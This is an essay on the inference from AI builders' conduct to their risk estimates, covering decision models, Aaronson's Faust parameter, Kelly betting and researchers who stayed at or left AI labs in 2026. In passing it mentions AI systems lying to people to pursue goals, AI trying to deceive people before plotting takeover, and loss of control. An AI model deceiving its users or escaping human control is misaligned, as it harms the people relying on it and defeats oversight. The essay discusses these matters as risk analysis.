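# Why AI builders' conduct does not reveal how risky they think AI is

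## What people infer from the decision to keep building

Some of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems warn that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent ruin of humanity's future. A person's risk estimate, written p and often called "p(doom)" in the industry, is the probability they assign to such a catastrophe from AI. Outsiders can hear what builders say about p but can't check whether they believe it, so many look at what builders do. They often conclude that the builders' real estimates must be low because the builders keep building. This reasoning is called the inference from conduct.

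The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, compared what AI builders write with what they do. In July 2026 more than 1,000 people signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned of "a real risk" that AI development could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Thompson observed that after begging the world to slow them down in such letters, most of the signatories go back to building more powerful AI and announce, almost bragging, that progress is accelerating. He imagined intelligent beings in the distant future reading all this and concluding that the writers were deluded, convinced that they had no choice but to build the thing they feared. Thompson thought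 the fear was real. Hours after he wrote this, an Anthropic researcher resigned over the same fear, and a much larger public began asking why people who fear AI keep building it.

### "They do not believe their own warnings"

In *The Big Whine*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) was blunter than Thompson. He argued that if Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, were really worried about catastrophe, they would shut their companies down. Baker compared them to a fertilizer company that discovers its product is a carcinogen able to kill millions, warns the public, and keeps shipping it. He suspected that the executives wanted the government to shield them from lawsuits over smaller disasters. He also noted that saying a product could destroy humanity is good advertising for companies about to sell shares. Baker granted that AI might conceivably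 lead to extinction, but he doubted that this possibility motivated the people talking about it.

Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, also made the commercial point that a buyer who hears that AI can wipe out civilization will trust it with work emails. But Serazio, who studies media and advertising, added that the danger could be real and the pitch could still work. This concession weakens the argument considerably, because many people have a financial motive for saying things they believe.

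Some builders may only half believe that AI is dangerous. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone. In an online supplement to the book, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they suggest that some executives follow the arguments in the abstract but don't expect catastrophe the way a person crossing a street expects cars. What these executives say in public, tell themselves and actually anticipate can differ. Yudkowsky and Soares base this mostly on tone, particularly the lack of grief or horror when someone remarks that AI will probably end the world. If they are right, some builders have no single risk estimate for an outsider to discover.

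What people said about AI risk before they had anything to sell is evidence that their warnings are not simply insincere. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a debate from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in the technology industry. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This evidence doesn't settle what Amodei thinks today, but it does mean that a sales motive isn't needed to explain the warnings, since people without one give them too.

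A reader can find the warnings absurd and still accept that the builders mean them. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball blames the AI industry for spreading a myth about brilliant men and machines beyond ordinary comprehension, but he thinks the industry's leaders now believe it.

### "They would die too"

Other people find the same conduct reassuring. They argue that if AI caused human extinction, its builders would die along with everyone else. In most corporate scandals one group profits while another gets hurt, and an executive can knowingly sell a harmful product and live comfortably on the proceeds. After extinction, nobody would be left to profit. Altman and Amodei have families, and even if they cared only about themselves, they would still have a reason to avoid extinction. They would not be alive to spend the money they had made, and nobody would be left to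 admire them. The same reasoning applies to the thousands of researchers and engineers at these companies, who would all have to be indifferent to their own deaths to keep building something they expected to kill everyone.

A commenter in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread on an internet forum, asks why executives would want an extra dollar if misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, kills them along with everybody else. The commenter adds that their social status after a success would be far higher if people found that they had tried to do their best for humanity. On this reasoning, the executives' interests match the public's. People infer that the danger must be small, because those who know the technology best are staking their own lives on it and so must expect it to go well. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the danger is enormous, expect many of their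 readers to raise this objection: "If everyone dies, they die too."

AI builders would be exposed to the danger themselves, so some people infer from their decision to keep building that they believe the risk is small, and from that belief that it is small. This is a good argument against the crudest story about greed, but the second inference has a poor record. *Making Sense of the Death Race* cites Thomas Midgley Jr., who got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe, and Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer killed in 1930 when his experimental engine exploded. A personal stake gives inventors a reason to be careful, but they can still misjudge the danger.

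Baker and the people who find the builders' conduct reassuring both infer belief from conduct. They assume that anyone who thought the danger substantial would stop, which is easily confused with the claim that such a person *ought* to stop. JD Vance, the US vice president, condemned the decision to keep building without doubting Amodei's belief about the danger. Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reports his advice to the AI companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop", and his remark that everybody he knows describes Amodei as earnest and his belief as deeply held.

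### A rule for deciding whether to build

The value of p at which a person would stop building depends on what they hope to gain, as a very simple model shows.

Give catastrophe a value of 0 and life without the technology a value of 1. Success has the value G, which is greater than 1 for anyone tempted to build. G captures the upside, the value a person places on AI going well, including cures, longer life, abundance and protection from other dangers. Someone who builds gets G with probability 1 − p and gets 0 with probability p. The average result, with each outcome weighted by its probability, is (1 − p)G. Someone who refrains gets 1 for certain. So a person builds if

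(1 − p)G > 1.

Rearranging gives p < 1 − 1/G. The right-hand side is the acceptable-risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which this person would still choose to build:

p* = 1 − 1/G.

Now take three invented people.

| Person | Risk estimate p | Value of success G | Average result of building | Cutoff p* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1.05 | 1.029 | 4.8% | builds |
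| B | 25% | 1.5 | 1.125 | 33.3% | builds |
| C | 10% | 1.05 | 0.945 | 4.8% | refrains |

B thinks catastrophe is much more likely than C does, and more than twelve times as likely as A does. Yet A and B both build AI, while C refuses to, so an observer who went by conduct alone would conclude that only C was worried.

B is not lying, and B's calculation includes B's own death, since the rule gives catastrophe a value of 0 for the builder. Builders who share everyone's fate have to count that loss, but they can count it in full and still decide that the gain is worth the risk.

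G depends on the loss from catastrophe as well as on enthusiasm for cures. G − 1 is the gain from success divided by the loss from catastrophe, and it equals the odds of catastrophe against success at the cutoff, p*/(1 − p*). For A and C, the gain is one-twentieth of the loss, so they accept odds of up to 1 to 20. For B, the gain is half the loss, so B accepts odds of up to 1 to 2.

So G also depends on how bad a person thinks catastrophe would be. One person may count only their own death, while another counts the deaths of eight billion people and the loss of every later generation. Suppose B came to regard catastrophe as ten times as bad but had the same hopes for success. With catastrophe again set at 0 and life without the technology at 1, B's G would drop from 1.5 to 1.05 and the cutoff from 33.3% to 4.8%. B would stop building even though B's risk estimate would still be 25%.

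### What building does show

Economists call this an identification problem. Different combinations of beliefs and values predict the same choice, so an observer cannot tell from the choice which combination a person holds. An observer who sees someone build learns only that the person's p is below their p*, not what either number is. That person might expect a modest risk and a modest upside, or a serious risk and a large upside. A formal proof extends this point from a single choice to a person's choices in general.

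The decision to keep building is still some evidence of how risky builders think AI is. Under the rule, a builder who estimates the risk at 50% must value success at more than 2, and one who estimates it at 90% must value it at more than 10. People who thought death nearly certain would need an extraordinary upside to go ahead. The shared-fate argument therefore makes it hard to believe that builders privately think doom is nearly certain. It is much less useful for telling whether their estimates are 1% or 20%, the range most of the debate is about.

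People's conduct reveals much more about how risky they think something is when an observer knows from another source how much risk they would accept. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, bridge engineers generally aim for a probability of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. If an engineer who keeps to that standard approves a bridge, her approval shows that she thinks the risk is below that level.

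Conduct can also reveal belief when we know only that a person's cutoff must be low. Baker's fertilizer company is an example. Farmers can buy other fertilizer, so the company's product adds little, while the harm it has been warned about is millions of deaths. A manufacturer who cared at all about the customers would stop at a tiny probability of that harm, so one who keeps shipping presumably does not believe the warning. The comparison applies to AI only if its builders also see little upside in it. Many of them expect AI to cure diseases and end scarcity. They may be fooling themselves, but their cutoff depends on how valuable they think AI will be.

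Baker reads the same conduct in the opposite way to Yudkowsky and Soares. Baker assumes that a decent person's cutoff is low and concludes that the executives' fear is mostly for show. *Making Sense of the Death Race* compares the bridge standard with the double-digit estimates common among AI researchers and concludes that the field has grown used to appalling risks, or in other words that its cutoff is far too high. (Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect half-belief, so this is only part of their explanation.) The decision to build fits both accounts, so any evidence for choosing between them has to come from elsewhere, such as Amodei's statements in 2013.

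The rule also assumes that if this builder stops, the technology won't be built, an outcome worth 1. In practice, others might build it instead. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes an OpenAI researcher who expects the company to destroy the world with or without their help, and who expects Google to do it if OpenAI closes. On those expectations, staying adds almost nothing to the danger and brings a large salary in the meantime. Such a person could keep working even if their estimate of the risk were far above the cutoff p*, so their decision to stay would not even show that their estimate is below it. Yudkowsky and Soares believe this explains some of what happens at the AI companies, though they do not think it is the main reason.

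The rule also ignores people's attitudes to risk, because it compares only average outcomes. Risk tolerance is a person's willingness to accept a chance of a very bad outcome for a chance of a very good one, and risk aversion is the opposite. (In economic models, risk aversion is how quickly extra gains lose value as a person gets more of them.) With B's numbers, building is 12.5% better than refraining on average, but it carries a one-in-four chance of losing everything. Many people would refuse that gamble even if they agreed with B about both the danger and the benefits.

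## Scott Aaronson's 2% and how readers mistook it for a forecast

In February 2023, Scott Aaronson said how much risk of catastrophe he would accept, which people seldom do, and some readers mistook his answer for a prediction. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who works mainly on quantum computing, was spending a year at OpenAI working on ways to make its products safer. People kept contacting him to say that the company was risking the future of humanity.

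### The Faust parameter

Aaronson replied to them in his blog post *Should GPT exist?* (GPT is the series of language models behind ChatGPT.) He wanted such models to exist, in large part out of curiosity. He reasoned that any model smart enough to be terrifying would also be smart enough to prove deep theorems that people can't, and perhaps to work out the quantum theory of gravity or what came before the Big Bang.

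He added that he wouldn't want to learn the answers if everyone died immediately afterwards. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the maximum probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions, as far as those questions have answers. The name recalls the legendary scholar who sold his soul for knowledge. Aaronson confessed that his own Faust parameter "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

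The Faust parameter is the highest risk of catastrophe Aaronson would accept for one particular prize. Under the decision rule in the previous section, a cutoff of 2% means the prize is worth about one forty-ninth of what a catastrophe would destroy. Aaronson's cutoff for AI as a whole could be higher, because he hoped for more from AI than answers. He had long been pessimistic about climate change, war and the survival of liberal democracy, and he wanted to see whether AI could help. The trade is also imaginary, because it guarantees the answers if catastrophe doesn't strike, which no real AI project can do.

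The definition doesn't include an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and some readers noticed. The second commenter under the post argued that Aaronson's position was inconsistent, because nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom below about 30%, and a person who would accept only 2% ought to oppose the technology. The commenter asked Aaronson for his own estimate. Another reader, commenting on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, also understood the 2% as the risk Aaronson would tolerate, and found it alarming. This reader noted that Aaronson's job was to prevent disasters, said one would hope he saw himself as the company's conscience, and wondered how much risk Sam Altman would accept if Aaronson would accept 2%.

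### The correction

Others thought Aaronson was estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked him why he believed the chance was "merely" 2%. In March, Aaronson pointed out in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never given that estimate. He then tried to make one, and realised that his answer depended heavily on how the question was worded.

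| Question | Aaronson's answer in early 2023 |
|---|---|
| What risk of existential catastrophe would he accept to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions? | perhaps as high as 2% |
| How likely is the generative AI race to play a central causal role in human extinction? | about 2% |
| How likely is that race to play a central causal role in saving humanity? | about 2%, maybe higher |
| How likely is an existential catastrophe in the coming century, from any cause? | well above 2%, even before AI |

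The first row gives the risk Aaronson would accept, and the other rows are forecasts. If engineers discovered that GPT's successors were easy to control, his estimate in the second row should fall, but he would have no reason to change the Faust parameter in the first. If he came to suspect that the great questions had dull answers, his Faust parameter should fall and his forecasts should stay the same.

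Unfortunately, the first two answers were the same number, so a reader who had misunderstood the first post could open the second, find "around 2%" and feel confirmed. Later that month, Alexander listed well-known people's estimates of the risk in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), with Aaronson at 2%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 10–20% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 90%. The entry for Aaronson was fair, because he had by then published a forecast of 2%, but that forecast covered only extinction in which the AI race was a central cause. He expected AI to be part of everything, and therefore involved somehow in any catastrophe, and he imagined survivors arguing about how much it had mattered. His figure would have been a good deal higher if he had counted every catastrophe in which AI played some part.

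Two people disagreed with Aaronson for different reasons, which shows that the risk he would accept is separate from the risk he expects. Mowshowitz, as Aaronson reported in the comments, thought a Faust parameter of 2% was fine or even low, and objected only to Aaronson's low estimate of the chance of doom. A commenter named Tom Bouely objected to the tolerance, calling a Faust parameter of 0.02 "absolutely insane" because he couldn't imagine anything worth even a thousandth of the love and happiness already in the world. He asked whether Aaronson would bet his children's lives at those odds. Aaronson replied that the answers might let his children live for millions of years, or save them from whatever would otherwise have killed them. Evidence about AI's dangers could not settle the argument with Bouely, because it was about what knowledge and longer life are worth.

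### Why he favoured going ahead

Aaronson favoured continuing AI research, "with extreme caution, but proceeding". Comparing his two figures of 2% does little to explain why, because a person whose estimate exactly equals their cutoff is indifferent between continuing and stopping.

His third figure matters more. If AI has a 2% chance of ending humanity and at least a 2% chance of saving it from something else, then building AI leaves humanity's chance of survival roughly the same or improves it. Even a very cautious person could accept that, and AI would also bring cures and discoveries. So it would probably be wrong to infer from Aaronson's support for AI that he was unusually willing to gamble. His support rested mostly on his forecasts, but he told one commenter that he was far from confident and didn't know how to compare the chance that AI destroys the world with the chance that AI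 saves it.

The phrase "extreme caution" is just as hard to define. When a commenter asked what it meant, Aaronson said it was all relative and that Yudkowsky might call the same thing "reckless abandon".

### What his job at OpenAI showed

An observer who knew only that Aaronson worked at OpenAI could have inferred very little about either of his numbers. In a podcast interview, Filan (2023) asked whether he had taken the job because the problems were interesting and he could make progress on them, whether or not they had much to do with AI killing everyone, and Aaronson said yes. He had avoided AI safety for years because it had neither a mathematical theory nor experiments to show researchers when they were wrong. GPT gave them something to test. He was also as amazed by the new models as everyone else.

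People with far higher risk estimates than Aaronson's wanted him to keep doing his work. When he visited the San Francisco Bay Area, friends asked him how he could defend a company that had set off a race with Google. He asked whether they would rather he stopped working on safety there. They told him to carry on exactly as he was, and wondered only why he didn't "seem more sad and defeated." His job could have attracted a researcher who thought doom was likely and wanted to reduce the danger, or one who thought it was remote but found the problems interesting.

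Aaronson himself drew an inference from conduct when he wrote that his colleagues at OpenAI obviously disagreed with shutting AI development down, "or they wouldn't be working there". This is more careful than inferring that they thought the danger was small, since it concerns only whether they thought development should continue. He also reported that none of them sneered at the case for a shutdown or called it paranoid. His inference can still be wrong about employees who would favor a shutdown but stay because they expect others to build AI anyway.

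### Alexander's argument against betting everything

Aaronson also warned against excessive caution in *Should GPT exist?* He argued that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but made nuclear power so expensive that they pushed the world towards fossil fuels and climate change. Alexander took up this comparison in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He agreed that technology in general is "a great bet" and that societies often lose by refusing it. But he argued that a sensible gambler never stakes everything on one bet, however good, and that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means doing so.

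The argument borrows a rule that the researcher John Kelly published in 1956 for choosing how much to stake on repeated bets. Suppose a gambler has $100 and a 98% chance of doubling whatever she stakes, but otherwise loses the stake. If she stakes it all, she will have $196 on average. For a bet that pays even money, Kelly's rule is to stake a fraction of her money equal to the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, here 98% − 2% = 96%. If she stakes $96, her average is slightly lower, at about $192, but a loss leaves her with $4 to start again. If she keeps playing and stakes everything every time, she is more likely than not to be broke after 35 rounds, whereas under Kelly's rule she always has some money left.

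A gambler who switches to Kelly's rule still puts the chance of losing at 2% and changes only how much she is willing to risk. Alexander's argument is therefore about the acceptable-risk cutoff, not the risk estimate. Applied strictly, it lowers the cutoff to zero. Kelly's rule maximises the average logarithm of the gambler's money, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no prize can make up for any chance of losing everything. On that view, Aaronson's Faust parameter is too high even if his forecast is right.

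Some readers missed this and asked Alexander where he got the idea that AI would kill everyone in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. That figure is the chance of losing at least once in ten fair coin flips. His own estimate of the risk from AI that month was around 33%. Like Aaronson's readers, they mistook a number in an argument about how much to risk for a prediction.

Readers who knew the mathematics raised better objections. Kelly's rule gives the best stake for someone who values money logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same. Alexander had asked his readers to imagine a gambler who values every extra dollar as much as the last, and several correctly pointed out that such a person should bet everything every time. Alexander's argument therefore can't show that staking civilization on a good enough bet is irrational. It appeals to people who already feel that losing everything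 is much worse than an average suggests.

A cutoff of exactly zero is also impractical. One reader asked whether physicists should stop looking for new particles because an experiment might conceivably destroy the universe. Others argued that refusing AI is also a gamble, since humanity might then die of something that AI could have prevented. If every option carries some chance of ruin, Kelly's rule scores each one at minus infinity and can't rank them. We then have to compare how likely each option is to end in ruin, which requires the forecasts in Aaronson's table.

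The most useful objection was that AI research needn't be a single bet. One reader described each new system as a separate bet and said that Kelly's rule supports betting more as long as the bets keep winning. This works only if the early failures are small enough to survive, which Aaronson expected. He told Filan that before any AI plots to take over the world, others will try to deceive people and do it badly, and that researchers can learn from watching them. But he conceded that if AI went suddenly from harmless to secretly hostile, he would agree with Yudkowsky that "it sounds like we're doomed". Developers can therefore treat AI as a series of modest bets, rather than the all-or-nothing bet that Alexander warned about, only if they don't expect the first serious failure to be fatal.

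### Whether Aaronson has changed his numbers

Aaronson never claimed much precision. He told Filan that if he were good at forecasting, he would be a billionaire investor instead of a professor. In his April 2023 post *Quips are what I've got*, he wrote that he had no belief system for deciding questions as large as whether to pause AI, though he had favoured proceeding only a few weeks earlier.

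By 2025 Aaronson was more worried. After reading a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that governments need to be more cautious about AI and that citizens should press them to do so. He still wasn't nearly as confident of doom as Yudkowsky and Soares. He doubted that an AI's goals would be as independent of its intelligence as they supposed, and he suspected that practical bottlenecks would slow an AI that tried to cover the earth with self-replicating machines.

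Aaronson said he changed his mind because of real events, including AI systems lying to people in pursuit of a goal, and he wished he had recognised earlier the risks that AI was likely to pose in his lifetime. That implies a higher risk estimate than he held in 2023, but he didn't say how much higher or mention the Faust parameter. The two figures of 2% appear to be the last he has published.

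## Two Anthropic researchers who shared a fear and chose differently

Aaronson's friends feared OpenAI more than he did but still wanted him to keep his job there. In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers publicly agreed that AI might kill everyone, but one resigned and the other stayed.

### What the researchers said

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns its general abilities from enormous amounts of data. On 8 September he announced on X that he was resigning. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he had accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were locked in a race because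 they believed no rival would be as responsible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that he was leaving the industry altogether.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence with what people intend and was not clearly on track to have one.

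Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, joined in the same week, speaking for himself, not Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If he is right, the people with the most power over what a lab builds are also the most afraid of it, the opposite of what an outsider would infer from their conduct. This is one insider's impression, and he gave no figures to support it.

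Paul Christiano, whom Alexander had listed at 10–20% in 2023, made news the day after Coxon resigned by joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation also appointed him to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI, and he attends meetings of the company's own board without a vote. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, quoted Christiano's fear of losing control of AI and wrote that Christiano had "just today joined OpenAI". That is broadly right, but it makes the move sound like a job building models.

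In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) said he was joining because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. He said the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He estimated the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He thought most people could die in such an event, so his figures cover more than the extinction that Hubinger had in mind.

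Christiano also told readers not to treat his joining as an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and he returned to its governance when he thought the danger had become acute, so it would be wrong to read his return as a sign that he felt reassured.

### How similar their fears were

Hubinger shared Coxon's fear but stayed, which suggests that fear alone doesn't decide whether people leave. However, the two men may not have been equally afraid. Neither Nolan nor The Next Web reports a probability from Coxon, so his risk estimate could be close to Hubinger's or several times higher. Hubinger also agreed with Coxon on less than many readers assumed. He endorsed Coxon's account of what people at the labs believe, but not the charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

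They may also have disagreed about how soon the danger would arrive. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. Hubinger's figure covers ten years. Nairobi Law Monthly reported that he called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about what might happen if AI began to improve itself. A researcher who expects the danger to come from later systems can keep working now and resign before they arrive, but one who expects to lose control next year has little time to wait.

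If Hubinger meant what he wrote, his case shows that a person can put the risk of extinction above 10% and stay at an AI company. But the fact that one researcher resigned and the other stayed doesn't prove that identical estimates can lead to opposite choices.

### Training models and studying their safety

Coxon and Hubinger did different work, which could explain their choices even if their fears were identical. Pretraining makes models more capable, so a pretraining researcher who leaves takes away some of the company's ability to build what he fears. An alignment researcher who leaves takes away some of the effort to control models and make them safer.

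The decision rule from the first section can be adapted to a single employee. Suppose other people will build the AI whether she stays or not. If she leaves, the probability of catastrophe is p. If she stays, it is p + d, where d is the difference her work makes. With success worth G and catastrophe worth 0, the average result is (1 − p)G if she leaves. If she stays it is (1 − p − d)G + b, where b is what she personally gets from the job, such as pay and interesting problems. She therefore stays if

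b > dG.

Her risk estimate p has dropped out. What matters is whether her own work raises or lowers the danger, and by how much. Here are two invented researchers who agree that the risk is 10%:

| Work | Risk if she leaves | Risk if she stays | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 10.00% | 9.99% | −0.01 percentage points |
| Pretraining | 10.00% | 10.01% | +0.01 percentage points |

With about eight billion people alive, a change of 0.01 percentage points in the risk of extinction amounts to 800,000 lives on average. A researcher who cares about all those people has a strong reason to stay in alignment or to leave pretraining. Both researchers would still make the same choices if they thought the risk was 50%, as long as their work made the same difference to it. For a researcher who cares only about herself, her own chance of dying would change by one in 10,000, and a large enough salary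 could keep her in pretraining.

An alignment researcher's decision to stay in the job can even be a sign that they think AI poses some danger, because someone who stays to reduce a danger must believe there is one. This is weak evidence in practice, since people also take safety jobs for other reasons, as Aaronson did.

The two kinds of work overlap more than the table shows. While at OpenAI, Christiano did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. It began as alignment research, and OpenAI later used it to turn its language models into ChatGPT. One commenter under Christiano's statement thought it unethical to work for OpenAI in any technical role, because the company would twist the work into "capabilities progress", but considered a board seat defensible. Alignment work may also depend on capabilities.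 Marks wrote that the plan, as far as there is one, is to make AIs good enough at alignment to align their successors, and that plan needs capable AIs. An alignment researcher may therefore be wrong about whether her work lowers the risk, and two people with the same job can disagree about it.

Even so, "working at an AI lab" is too broad to describe anyone's conduct. It covers both pretraining and alignment research, and could be stretched to include Christiano's seat on a committee. Anyone inferring something from a person's decision to stay should at least ask what work that person does.

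### Influence, money and moral rules

The kind of work can't be the whole explanation, because safety researchers resign too. Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's leading safety researchers, left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products" and said he had long disagreed with its leaders about priorities, until they reached a breaking point. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic and had helped deploy defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, left in 2026. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* made fun of how vaguely he explained his concern, so little can be inferred about his motive. Leike's departure is more informative because he gave specific reasons for leaving important safety work.

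The explanation with the most direct support is that people work at Anthropic because they expect to have influence from inside. Marks wrote that he works there because he hopes to reduce the chance of extinction, and Christiano gave a similar reason for joining the board. Hubinger did not explain in the quoted post why he stays. The Next Web suggested that the argument about less careful rivals was enough to keep him there, but that is the outlet's interpretation. Hubinger leads alignment research, so Marks's reason is at least as likely to be the one that keeps him there.

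It is unclear how much influence Christiano will have. Another commenter quoted an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general that lets the Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. A skeptic said that most of the danger comes earlier, from training a model and running it internally. If so, the committee could still act too late.

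Leaving can also be a way to gain influence. Coxon urged other researchers to call for different conditions rather than keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". His post had more than 110 million views within days, which he probably didn't expect. More senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026), but reached fewer people. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Coxon was "totally unaware of what was going to come."

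Money doesn't explain why Coxon left, since leaving cost him money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees had to stay six before they owned their shares outright. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon still had a financial interest in AI through his OpenAI shares, and someone without them might have found it harder to leave.

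It is harder to tell whether money keeps others in their jobs. Marks lists commercial incentives among the reasons developers continue. Readers discussed this problem in the comments on Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, in which he announced that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI. One argued that staff who influence risk assessments should ideally sell their AI-related shares. An Anthropic employee replied that owning shares didn't affect their decisions much. The employee may well be right, but people are poor judges of their own bias, and none of the reports on Hubinger covers what he owns.

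Coxon may also have followed a moral rule against taking part in something he considered wrong. Such a rule would require him to refuse even if refusing changed nothing, which fits his impatience with the excuse that AI is "happening anyway". The rule also fits his view, as The Next Web summarised it, that private companies should not make this decision alone. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety and feared that the race would force it to cut corners later, which is a worry about consequences. He may have held both views, and his statements don't show which one made him resign.

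There is no good evidence that Hubinger tolerates more risk than Coxon does. He stayed, but someone can find a risk intolerable and stay to reduce it. Marks, for example, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down".

### A sales pitch, a sincere belief or a mistake

Hubinger's post alarmed people far outside the industry. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many saw it as either a terrible communications blunder or a deliberate attempt to market Anthropic through fear, weeks before the company sold shares. The article compared him to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

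Serazio, the advertising scholar who argued that a true warning can still sell a product, counted Coxon's alarm as part of the industry's sales pitch, "intentional or not". But whether the warnings are marketing depends heavily on intent. If they were a deliberate pitch, we would expect the people giving them to have something to sell, to sound more frightened in public than in private, and to want talented colleagues to stay. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares and urged his former colleagues to reconsider their work. His remaining shares were in OpenAI, which he criticised at least as harshly. He also told the Journal that executives and senior researchers sound measured in public and express sharper fear in private, which is the opposite of what a publicity campaign would produce, though we have only his word for it.

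The marketing explanation fits Hubinger better because he still works for the company, and the timing fits too. But a company seeking investors would be unlikely to choose to announce that it has no plan for making its most ambitious product safe. If the pitch was unintentional, Serazio's claim is about how warnings affect buyers and investors. That may be true, but it doesn't help us predict who will resign or tell whether the speakers are afraid.

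Goedecke argued that AI builders' fears are sincere. He described the crudest form of the inference from conduct, which holds that nobody can really believe AI might end humanity, because anyone who did would be bombing data centers instead of posting online. Like Alexander, Goedecke replied that the fears are older than the companies, and he traced them back about two decades. He also gave reasons why a believer might build AI. An AI powerful enough to end humanity might also be powerful enough to save it, and if the first superintelligence can stop all its rivals, someone who thinks they can align one has a reason to build it first.

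If this account is right, some of the most frightened people would be working hardest inside the labs, which matches what Marks said about senior staff. Believers would leave when they stopped trusting their own lab to win the race safely, which fits Coxon's resignation. The account is plausible partly because it fits both choices, since a sincere believer could stay or leave depending on their beliefs about rivals and their own usefulness. Goedecke's defense of the believers' honesty is useful because he doesn't share their belief and finds the prospect of extinction too silly to credit.

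The computer scientist Cal Newport also thought the fear was sincere, but mistaken. He believed that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI saw themselves as racing to create a power that would heal the world or destroy it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argued that the companies don't know how to build superintelligence and that doing so would still require many key innovations. He expected harm from cyberattacks by poorly supervised AI agents, programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out.

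If Newport is right, people who stop believing in superintelligence should lose interest in the race, while committed believers should stay. But Coxon left still believing in it. Marks also reports that senior staff are more afraid than newcomers, although experience should reduce the fear if it is mistaken. Newport could answer that companies like these promote the most committed believers. Whether the fear is justified depends on the technology, so who leaves and who stays can't settle it. The technology's recent progress is a problem for Newport's case. A reader pointed out under his post that the best models scored below 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September.

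Newport also drew an inference from conduct. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* claimed that the companies could stop developing their most dangerous agents with almost no effect on expected revenue. From this, Newport guessed that ideology, more than profit, kept them going. Marks, who works at Anthropic, attributed the continued development to commercial incentives and fear of rivals. Newport wrote that the Anthropic researchers had declared "no interest in stopping". He quoted the first point of Marks's thread, about extinction, but not the fifth, in which Marks says how badly many of his colleagues want to slow down.

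## Charles Jones's model: how the value of abundance and cures changes the acceptable risk

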